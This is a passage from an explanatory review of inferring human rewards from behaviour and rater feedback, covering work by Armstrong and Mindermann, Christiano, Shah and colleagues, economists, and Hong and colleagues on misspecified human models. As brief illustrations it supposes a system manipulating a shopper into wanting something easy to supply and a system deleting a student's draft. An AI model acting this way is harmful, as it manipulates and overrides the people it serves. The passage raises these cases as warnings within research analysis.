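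This shows that a short video can change raters' answers. It doesn't show that the changed answers produce a better car, because the researchers didn't train one on them. They recommend telling raters about the agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. They add that the footage must be representative. A developer who hid the crashes could use the same method to get the answers she wanted.

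### Raters who know that they are teaching

People may also change their answers without the developer encouraging them to. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

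According to WashU, the researchers' university, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their decisions were no longer training the AI.

Suppose a player would normally accept $2 but rejects it because she wants the AI to learn fairness. A system that treats this as an ordinary choice infers that she dislikes the unfair split more than she values $2. She may instead have given up the $2 to influence how the AI treats other people. Both are preferences, but they predict different behaviour when no AI is learning from her.

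Her reasons are uncertain, however. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the setting may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The persistence of the effect is a problem for anyone who hopes to change people's answers without changing their values, because it could be a habit or a change in how much the players care about fairness.

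Rating guidelines for language models already prescribe a loose standard of judgement, such as which reply is more helpful, harmless or honest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research finding that raters have a lot of discretion in interpreting such principles and often reach different judgements. When two raters disagree, a developer can't easily tell whether they want different things or interpret "helpful" differently.

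Such guidelines also supply part of the reward function that the system is supposed to infer, which the experiments with the van were designed to avoid. An instruction to favour harmless replies specifies what the rater should value, whereas an instruction to judge by regret specifies how she should turn her reward function into an answer. It would therefore be a mistake to treat answers given under such guidelines as a record of the rater's own wishes, though the developer may not want such a record.

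### Does the reward function stay the same?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every subject the rewards before asking any questions. This let them check the answers against a known reward function, but their study therefore can't show that the intervention leaves people's own values unchanged. A subject who has been taught that a sheep carries a penalty of 50 has no reason to revise that figure just because the question mentions "decision-making".

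People's real preferences may be easier to disturb. If the driver who likes the coast road were asked which of two routes "reflects better decision-making", she might pick the motorway because scenery doesn't sound like a sensible reason for choosing a road. The system would then infer that she doesn't care about the view, and her answers would fit the regret model perfectly under that false reward function. An experimenter could test for this by asking people about their own tastes in several ways and comparing the inferred rewards.

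The trained subjects did not always accept the standard they applied. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. This disagreement need not be harmful if the algorithm interprets answers according to the standard the raters were told to apply. For example, a rater can correctly report which van has earned more so far while thinking that the other is better placed. But if the algorithm treats her answer as a judgment of which clip is better overall, it will learn something she doesn't believe.

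The study also doesn't show that training can correct people's biases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set aside irrationality, risk aversion and uncertainty, and say only that their methods may generalise to models that include them. A developer could train the person who turns down most of the coin tosses to judge them by their average payoff. Her answers might well change, but if her caution is a real preference, the training would only hide it.

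### Is it easier to change the person or the model?

Chan and colleagues expected that learning a model of people's irrationality would be easier than making people rational. Careful training in one simple game did not bring people's answers closer to the regret model in another game, which gives this expectation some support.

The developer, though, only needs a rater to answer one type of question in a particular way for the length of a session, not to be rational in general. Most subjects who learned to add up the score so far could do that. Chan and colleagues themselves suggested training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, which is also a way of fitting people to a model.

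Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reply that even a perfect description of how people answer might be a bad one to learn from, because the calculations could be intractable or the algorithm could need too many answers. With the regret model, for example, the algorithm has to work out the optimal behaviour again each time it revises its estimate of the reward function, in order to compute regret. Knox and colleagues avoided the full calculation by approximating it from a set of policies prepared in advance, but learning was still slower than with partial return, which only requires adding up rewards. They expect better approximations to be developed, as happened for inverse reinforcement learning, which faced a similar burden.

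That reply justifies choosing a model partly for convenience. Partial return is easier to teach and to compute than regret, but the experiments show that answers based on it can leave the reward function undetermined. Change in expected return has a similar weakness in tasks that involve chance. More consistent raters don't solve this. In the gamble with a prize of 9 or 11, a rater who follows partial return reveals the size of the prize only through her occasional errors, so training her never to err would remove the information the system needs. Relatedly, Chan and colleagues found that some biases make behaviour more informative. A developer who prescribes a model therefore has to check both whether people can follow it and what their answers can reveal about the reward function.

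Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest prescribing different preference models and collecting a separate set of answers under each. Their example is a lottery ticket that costs 2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000. Assume that raters answer without noise under both models. Under partial return, they prefer a winning ticket to no ticket and no ticket to a losing one, so the system learns that winning is good and losing is bad, but not whether to buy. Under regret, they prefer no ticket to either outcome and are indifferent between winning and losing. The system can learn from these answers not to buy, but it can't learn that winning is better than losing.

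From both sets of answers, the system can infer that a win is worth more than nothing but not enough to justify the odds. If a loss costs 2, the reward for winning must lie between 0 and 1,998, since at 1,998 the ticket would break even. The true figure is 998. Answers about tickets with different odds would narrow the range. Nobody has yet tested whether the same people can switch between the two standards without mixing them up. Some subjects struggled to apply regret in a new game, which suggests that switching would take some care.

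## Can behaviour alone separate mistakes from values?

The person who turns down favourable coin tosses may be overreacting to losses, or she may really mind losing that much. More bets of the same kind won't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even someone who knew what she would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what she wants without assuming something about how she plans.

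### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. Applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy π:

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows a person's policy π and how the world works. The observer can therefore predict everything the person does and has nothing left to learn by watching. The only remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward function, and any pair that produces π is a candidate.

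Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose a driver takes the coast road in dry weather and the motorway in rain. She may love the sea, hate it, or care only about how many lorries she passes. For each of these reward functions, some planner sends her down the same roads.

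The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in optimal behaviour is milder than the ambiguity that arises when a person's rationality is unknown. Part of it is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. An observer can remove much of the rest by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. When the person's rationality is unknown, more environments may not help, because the observer can explain whatever she does there by changing the planner, the assumed rule by which she turns rewards into actions, without changing the rewards.

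The theorem matters because the candidate reward functions don't all recommend similar actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show how large the resulting loss can be, using a bound from Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted reward signals. The bound concerns a policy's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. For any policy the agent might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

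A short calculation shows why. Take any reward function R and its negative, −R, which turns every reward into a penalty of the same size. Changing the sign makes the worst policy the best one, so an agent that follows policy π has these regrets:

regret under R = best total − π's total

regret under −R = π's total − worst total

Whatever the agent does, its regrets under R and −R add up to the best possible total reward under R minus the worst, so at least one of them is at least half that difference. If the coast road is worth 1 under R and the motorway −1, an assistant that always picks the coast road has a regret of 0 under R and 2 under −R. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 under both, and no policy has an expected regret below 1 under both.

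### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer could likewise give simpler pairs a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object. They construct three absurd pairs that fit the driver's behaviour perfectly and are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

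| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her | What a rational agent would do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake | Copy her |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake | Anything except what she does |

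The argument that these pairs are simple has two steps. First, we can turn a program for any pair that fits her behaviour into a program for the behaviour itself by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so the behaviour is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. Second, we can turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the three absurd pairs by adding a few lines, such as "give 1 if the action is the one she would take". If the simplest sensible pair takes a million bits to write down and each addition takes 100, the greedy pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

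A fourth alternative is more worrying because it looks like a real theory of a person. Start from the sensible pair (p, R), and define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The sensible pair might describe a driver who loves the sea and slightly overestimates the danger of wet roads. The reversed pair would then describe her as hating the sea and systematically pursuing what she hates, with the same misjudgement about wet roads. Writing the reversed pair takes only two extra minus signs. An agent that planned perfectly for −R would give her the worst life it could.

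### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first theorem and the regret bound outright, but their results about simplicity depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long. They therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as negating a function or finding a maximum take only a short program. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

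Even in a reasonable language, two theories that are "about as simple" as each other can differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a theory for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits, though tiny in a program of a million bits, changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The proof limits how much the sensible pair and the reversed one can differ in length but doesn't show which is shorter, so a simplicity prior might still favour the sensible pair. An observer would have no reason to trust that preference, though, since it could depend on a detail of the language.

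Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so that a simplicity prior would favour the absurd ones. They can't prove this because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Their main evidence is the amount of detail that a full account of human error would require. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to specify the size of such effects for each good and each person. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one account adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the sensible pair would still only tie with the absurd ones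 if the conjecture were false.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the behaviour it reproduces. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three absurd pairs in the table, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

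Physicists can separate a system's laws from its starting state because they can start many systems in states they have measured and check that one set of laws covers them all. Without that check, they could not rule out a fake "law" that produces the same history from any starting state. By the reasoning above, such a law is nearly as simple as the real laws and the real starting state together. The equivalent check for people would be to watch one planner work on several known reward functions, but an observer can do that only if he already has some way of knowing those reward functions.

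### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, and they concern which reward functions are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A descriptive model that includes a reward function therefore needs at least one normative assumption, even if its author only wants to describe people.

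Noisy rationality is itself a strong assumption of this kind, because it implies that whatever people choose more often is better for them. A weaker assumption might concern how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, as if he had them, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and be judging her chances of winning by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging her chances by his confidence. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

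If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. But he would have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" stands for that, and a human brain has no labels. In practice we would probably watch Alice play a hand where she knows Bob's cards. This test works because we already assume that she wants the same thing in both hands and acts sensibly on what she knows.

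The lack of a normative assumption becomes more dangerous when the system can influence the person. A manipulative advert may persuade someone to buy a product, and a system could explain the purchase by supposing that she likes it. Suppose it gives this explanation a probability of only 1%. To use invented numbers, leaving her alone is worth 10. If it manipulates her into wanting something very easy to supply, the result is worth 200 if the explanation is right and 9 if it is wrong. The expected value of manipulating her is then

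0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91

so the system manipulates her. An assumption that people's choices under manipulation reveal nothing about their reward functions would prevent this, but no record of purchases could supply that assumption.

### Better prediction is not enough

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a related argument in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines engineers with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They have to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy" problem because real engineers have far less to work with. He still considers it far from solved.

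Christiano argues that engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, and with enough data they could predict a person perfectly. But a perfect prediction includes her mistakes, so a system that acted on it would only imitate her. To do better than she does, the system has to leave out some of her behaviour, and the model of her errors determines which parts. Christiano therefore calls that model "the main affair". Engineers can't use accuracy to check whether they have separated her mistakes from her preferences correctly, because reclassifying an action from a mistake to a preference leaves the predictions unchanged.

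Christiano doubts that a complete list of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science may not help either, because the most principled account of what the brain optimises may be reproductive success, which people don't want an assistant to pursue for them. He makes an exception for narrow tasks. People are close to rational when they drive from one place to another, so a simple model of their errors is good enough, as the route planner in Google Maps suggests. He doesn't expect a simple model to work for designing a city or running a company.

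The essay doesn't prove its claim, and "any reasonable approximation" is vague. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim for one precise version of the problem. Neither argument shows that the necessary assumptions must be strong.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how little a system could assume about human biases, because they worried about assuming the wrong one. For example, a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper might start a month early and still miss the deadline after several sleepless nights because she underestimated the work. A system that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

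Shah and colleagues had the system learn the planner instead of choosing a bias. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This alone is not enough, because a reversed planner can also stay the same across environments. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows her reward function for some of the tasks.

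They represented the planner by a *value iteration network*, a neural network that imitates the usual way of calculating values on a grid. In each round, it updates every square's value from the values of the squares around it, keeping the value of the best move. Training can change how it weighs the neighbouring squares, so it can learn to plan as a cautious or overconfident person would. The system can either hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until the network reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

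The two assumptions led to two algorithms. The first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. The second had no known rewards, so it first trained the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal agents, so that it would stay close to optimal. It then used the planner to make a first estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour, and finally adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit that behaviour better.

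The simulated people moved around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. There were six types: optimal, Naive about temptation, Sophisticated about temptation, myopic, overconfident that their moves would succeed, and underconfident. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by following it, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

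| Planner used for inference | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann chooser | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation in place of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

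Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. The gains were largest for people whose choices were noisy and who also struggled with temptation. For the noisy Naive person, the planner learned from known rewards scored 98.5%, while the planner that assumed only Boltzmann noise scored 77.3%.

But the network planned poorly. For the optimal person, it scored only 87.3% even with the correct assumption that she was optimal, while an exact calculation scored 98.1%. The network lost about eleven points even though there was no bias to correct. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

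Their table supports that conclusion only for people without noise. For them, the exact calculation beat both learned planners by about nine points, although it didn't account for their biases. For noisy people, it did far worse than the learned planners and about as badly as the network that assumed optimality, which suggests that it also expected very little noise. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating a person's reliability does great harm, so an exact calculation with a realistic β might have done much better, but Shah and colleagues don't report one. They also point out that a system can score well on the task just by finding the best square and staying there.

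When the system learned the planner and rewards together from scratch, it predicted the optimal person's moves on new grids 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% when it began from an optimal planner. It was also the best predictor of all five biased people whose choices had no noise. Yet its reward functions earned only 2.6% of the maximum, so an engineer who chose the system with the most accurate predictions would have ended up with nearly worthless rewards. Christiano, and Armstrong and Mindermann, had described this problem in theory, and this result showed it in an actual learning system.

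### What stronger learners have changed

Shah and colleagues expected their approach to improve as neural networks became better at planning. Networks have since become far more powerful, but researchers have mostly used them to represent the reward function. Rawat and Rust report that the reward function in the Google Maps system has 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips. They also describe GLADIUS, a 2025 method that uses one neural network for the values of actions and another for the expected value of what follows. It can handle very large tasks, but it still models human choice with the softmax formula.

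Some researchers have improved the planner by hand. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who plans a little, acts, and plans again. Their system can infer her goal even from a plan that fails. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) is about robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations. It uses one Boltzmann formula for the person's choice of strategy and another for how well she carries it out, so the system can distinguish a bad plan from a clumsy movement. Both methods assume the planner's general form and infer the goal.

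*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) comes closer to learning the planner. The ordinary Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent, so seeing one doesn't help predict the next. The newer model assigns probabilities to whole policies and updates them as a person acts, so it can pick up her consistent habits. In a cooperative kitchen game, it predicted real people far better than the ordinary model and about as well as behaviour cloning, which needed vast amounts of human data. However, the model was given the game's reward function. The paper suggests that the same model may also improve reward inference, but it doesn't test this.

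Other methods assume that people improve, rather than that they are near optimal. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) describes a method by Jacq and colleagues that treats a learner's later actions as better than her earlier ones, then infers her rewards from those comparisons. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a learner whose estimates converge on the truth. They stress that Boltzmann noise alone doesn't describe learning, since it represents a lasting inability to pick the best option. These assumptions are weaker than near-optimality but still normative, so a smoker whose habit grows would look like someone gradually discovering how much she enjoys cigarettes.

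None of these methods learns a largely unrestricted planner from real people and then uses it to infer unknown rewards, so it is unclear whether a modern network would avoid the eleven-point loss. Even a better network would need a normative assumption.

### How economists separate preferences from beliefs

Economists usually treat people as perfect planners who have some hidden reasons for their choices. They have asked whether behaviour determines a person's rewards, her beliefs about where each action leads, and her discount factor, and Rawat and Rust explain that it doesn't. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, behaviour gives only 10 numbers, the probability of choosing one of the actions in each state. The unknowns include 20 rewards, 180 probabilities that describe her beliefs, and the discount factor.

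Rawat and Rust also give a reward function that fits any behaviour at all:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

This formula sets the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. With β = 1, a softmax planner given these rewards reproduces her behaviour exactly, without looking ahead, because every state has a value of zero. The formula reproduces noisy behaviour just as the greedy pair reproduces behaviour without noise, even though the planner is now fixed. So knowing the planner is not enough to determine the rewards.

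The driver on the ring road shows what further assumptions can do. All we can infer from her trips is that

minutes she believes it saves + her liking for it, in minutes = 5

Economists commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Under that assumption, she knows the ring road actually takes her five minutes longer, so she must like it enough to make up for ten extra minutes. If we assume instead that she cares only about time, she must believe that the road saves her five minutes.

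Assuming rational expectations is still not enough to determine rewards in general. Economists usually also assume that they know the discount factor and the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. With these assumptions, behaviour determines all the other rewards. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the anchor was the option to stop reading, which the researchers assumed was worth zero from then on. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly but predict badly how people would act in new circumstances.

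An economist who can observe the same person in two environments doesn't need the anchor. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that the person's behaviour in both environments determines the rewards up to a constant, if the actions' effects differ enough between the two. Their result depends on knowing how the person plans, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

If we know people's rewards, we can also infer their beliefs from their choices. Anderson and colleagues studied where professional tennis players aim their serves, and assumed that the players care only about winning the game. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the economists could then estimate how likely each player thought he was to win with each kind of serve. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. The assumption about rewards is reasonable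 for professionals, but a player who also wanted to save energy for the next game would seem to have mistaken beliefs.

Some predictions hold even when the rewards are uncertain, and economists can test others in the field. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which a model estimated from an experiment's control group accurately predicted the behaviour of the group that received the treatment. These results are good evidence that the rewards and beliefs together predict behaviour under new conditions, but they don't show that the economists separated the two correctly, because a reversed pair would have made the same predictions.

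Rawat and Rust concede that people can't be perfect planners, since a self-taught chess program now beats all of them. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether such people fail because they hold false beliefs or because they can't work out the best action.

### What would settle it in practice

A simple experiment would be to show the driver the real travel times and see which road she takes the next morning. If she changes roads, she was probably mistaken about the time, and if she stays on the ring road, she probably likes it. This interpretation assumes that the figures don't change her tastes and that her informed choices are better evidence of what she wants than her uninformed ones. Both assumptions are normative, but few people would reject them in this case.

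Researchers could test whether a system can learn people's planners by giving people known rewards on one set of tasks and having the system learn a planner from their behaviour. The same people would then do a second set of tasks, with rewards that the researchers know and the system doesn't. To pass, the system would have to infer those rewards better using the learned planner than using an exact noisily rational planner with a measured β. Ghosal and colleagues ran a smaller, similar experiment with seven people, but they fitted only β and used the same kind of grid throughout.

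The second set should also include tasks of a different kind. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they rely on rules of thumb that suit each one. If a planner learned from a driving game failed on a shopping task, developers would need known rewards for every kind of task they wanted the system to handle. Experimenters can provide these for games and routes by telling people what to aim for. But nobody can assign a reward function to someone who is deciding whether to have children, so researchers would have no correct answer to compare with the system's estimate.

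## How accurate must the descriptive model be?

Any planner that a developer writes down or learns from data will be partly wrong. She can tolerate small errors and keep reducing them if a nearly correct planner gives a nearly correct reward function. But if a small error can make the inferred reward function badly wrong, a more accurate psychological model may never be enough. Researchers have proved theorems supporting each possibility, and the results differ largely because the researchers define a small error differently.

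### Wrong assumptions about actions, information and plans

In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans list three things that a system can get wrong about a person. It may wrongly assume that she can take an action, and conclude that she avoids it because she dislikes the result. It may also wrongly assume that she has some information. If she walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. Finally, it may miss a long-term plan. A website records the hours a student spends reading course notes, but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets afterwards, so she appears to read the notes for fun.

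Even deciding what counts as an action requires an assumption. Suppose someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Philosophers could argue about whether the reflex reveals anything about the pilot's values, but software that labels actions in a video will either count it as an action or not, even if its designers never considered the question.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated reward inference for Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. The work gives her a reward of −1, and the system has to infer how much she values finishing. After she has waited six days, a system that models her as optimal apart from noise infers with very high confidence that finishing is worth less than 1 unit to her. When she finishes on the ninth day, the system attributes her choices mostly to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A system that allows for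 hyperbolic discounting never infers with high confidence that she doesn't care about finishing. The first system's error would matter most if it acted on the sixth day, for example by cancelling the task.

A model can predict behaviour accurately and still make such mistakes. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work correctly predicts her behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. The true theory could predict all 100, but if the modeller gets a few details wrong, it might predict only 98 and score lower than the false theory. Shah and colleagues later ran into this problem in practice, when the model that most accurately predicted the behaviour of several simulated people learned nearly worthless rewards.

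People who work towards a goal may work differently from people who enjoy the work, so finer predictions could expose the false theory. Steinhardt and Evans think this argument is reasonable but not safe to rely on. Linguists expected models built on grammatical structure to predict text best, yet simpler models that used only the preceding words did better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, such as what happens on day 100.

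### Options that the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a system is wrong about the options a person chose from. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the only one she notices, which has flashy packaging, a higher price and fewer peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

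The damage depends on which options the system adds or leaves out. Suppose a driver who dislikes driving knows of two roads to work, one taking 50 minutes and the other 60, and chooses the 50-minute road. A system with β = 1 starts with two equally likely hypotheses: each minute of driving lowers her reward by 0.1 units, or raises it by 0.1 units.

| Roads the system thinks she chose from | Probability it gives to her disliking driving |
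|---|---|
| 50 and 60 minutes (correct) | 73% |
| 20, 30, 50 and 60 minutes | 12% |
| 20, 30 and 50 minutes | 4% |

In the last row, the system's list leaves out the road she rejected and includes two better roads she has never heard of. Her choice is the worst on that list, so the system infers with near certainty that she likes being in the car.

Freedman and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation where a person wants to cross a grid quickly and touch as little lava as possible. She could demonstrate only two routes, both long and bad, and she picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model incorrectly treated all her alternatives as shorter and safer, so the robot inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible on the grid and touch as much lava as possible.

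To see how often such errors matter, Freedman and colleagues randomly generated 24 cases of each of five types. They measured the loss as the extra true reward the robot would have earned if it had known the person's real options. When both lists contained the best option, the average loss was close to zero. When the person lacked the best option and the robot's list included all of her options, the average was 0.23. When she lacked the best option and the robot's list also omitted some of her options, as in the last row of the table, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. The median loss was zero for every type, so the high averages came from a minority of very bad cases.

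Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about options can cancel out on average. If the person would give the same demonstration from either of two lists of options, then swapping her list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero if both arrangements are equally likely. There is no reason to expect real blind spots to be so symmetrical, and they acknowledge that random lists are unrealistic. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square called the "goal", because people often take the word to mean the end. She therefore overlooked a route that avoided the lava, and the robot's loss was 0.67.

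Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes a complete reversal less likely. In the driver's case, adding the 60-minute road raises the probability of the truth from 4% to 12%, which is still far too low. A long list also can't help when the person has overlooked something. The robots in the peanut and goal examples went wrong because their lists were already too long.

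### A tiny bias with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in the model of a person limits the error in the inferred reward function. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's. They describe the reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and measure its error by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of θ.

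In their first theorem, they prove that no such limit exists in general when actions can vary continuously. In their example, a person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. She likes low settings if θ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. The system observes her choose 1 and, using a Boltzmann model, infers that θ is close to 1.

But suppose that people with θ near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a setting within an interval a trillionth wide around 1. This quirk affects only about one choice in 3,000, so the model describes these people almost perfectly. Yet if one of them picks 1, using the model to infer θ from that single choice gives an answer that is as wrong as possible. This isn't bad luck with the data in the usual sense, because no other single point on the dial is as probable for such a person.

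Hong and colleagues state that the squared error can always exceed half its largest possible value. This can't be right if θ is a single number and the estimate falls in the middle of its range, because the squared error is then at most a quarter of that value. A quarter is still a very large error, so the theorem's main point holds. A stronger objection, which Hong and colleagues raise themselves, is that the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the system happens to observe, and nothing would make a real bias line up with the data like this.

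### When a better model guarantees a better estimate

Their second theorem gives a limit under an extra assumption, called strong log-concavity:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The first average is over the data sets the person might produce, and the second is over the situations she encounters. The assumption is that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c, so an action that becomes less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again as θ rises further.

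With plenty of data, the inferred θ fits the person's choices under the system's model at least as well as the true θ does, and the KL divergence limits how much better it can fit. Because the curve bends, moving away from the inferred θ worsens the fit by at least c/2 times the squared distance. Since the true θ can't fit much worse than the inferred θ, it can't be far from it.

For example, suppose a driver takes the coast road on 80% of mornings, while the model would predict 75% given her true preference. The KL divergence is 0.007. If the candidate preferences lead the model to predict anything from 10% to 90%, then c is 0.09 at β = 1, and the theorem limits the error to 0.39 units of reward. The actual error is 0.29. If the candidates include preferences strong enough for a prediction of 99%, c falls to about 0.01 and the limit rises to 1.19. The guarantee weakens when very reliable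 choosers are possible, because it is hard to infer from their choices how strong their preferences are.

The limit that Hong and colleagues call linear is a limit on the squared error, so halving the KL divergence reduces the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

They also derive limits on the KL divergence for particular biases. If a person and the model use discount factors γ* and γ, then

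average KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives 40. A model that assigned equal probability to all four actions could never have a divergence above 1.39, so a developer can learn almost nothing from the formula about the size of the error in this case. The formula does show that the divergence disappears as the discount factors converge. A similar formula covers false beliefs about the effects of actions.

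Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid on which going up is best when θ is low or high, but not in between. They warn that someone who relied on the theorem in such a case could unknowingly make catastrophically bad inferences.

Their simulations were more encouraging. On small grids, a person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer square with a reward of 1. The system had to infer the goal's reward, which was 3. The simulated people either underestimated how often their moves went astray or discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model, but less than proportionally. The same happened in *Lunar Lander*, where the system had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged the engines' power or were still learning to fly.

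Hong and colleagues had ten people play a version of the game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' combined flights and used it in place of a person. The system's model of the player began as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the imitation policy. As the model became more accurate, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved, and small modelling errors did not appear to cause terrible estimates.

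This evidence is weaker than it looks. Mixing in the right answer moves the model directly towards the truth, whereas a psychologist's adding a bias to a model may improve some predictions and worsen others. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer, so the system had few ways to go wrong.

### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) apply a stricter test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the system has unlimited data and may consider any reward function. They call a model robust to a certain kind of person if it always leads to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the person's true reward function. They also consider a more demanding standard, which requires the learned reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. The full ranking matters if an agent can't carry out the best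 policy and has to choose another.

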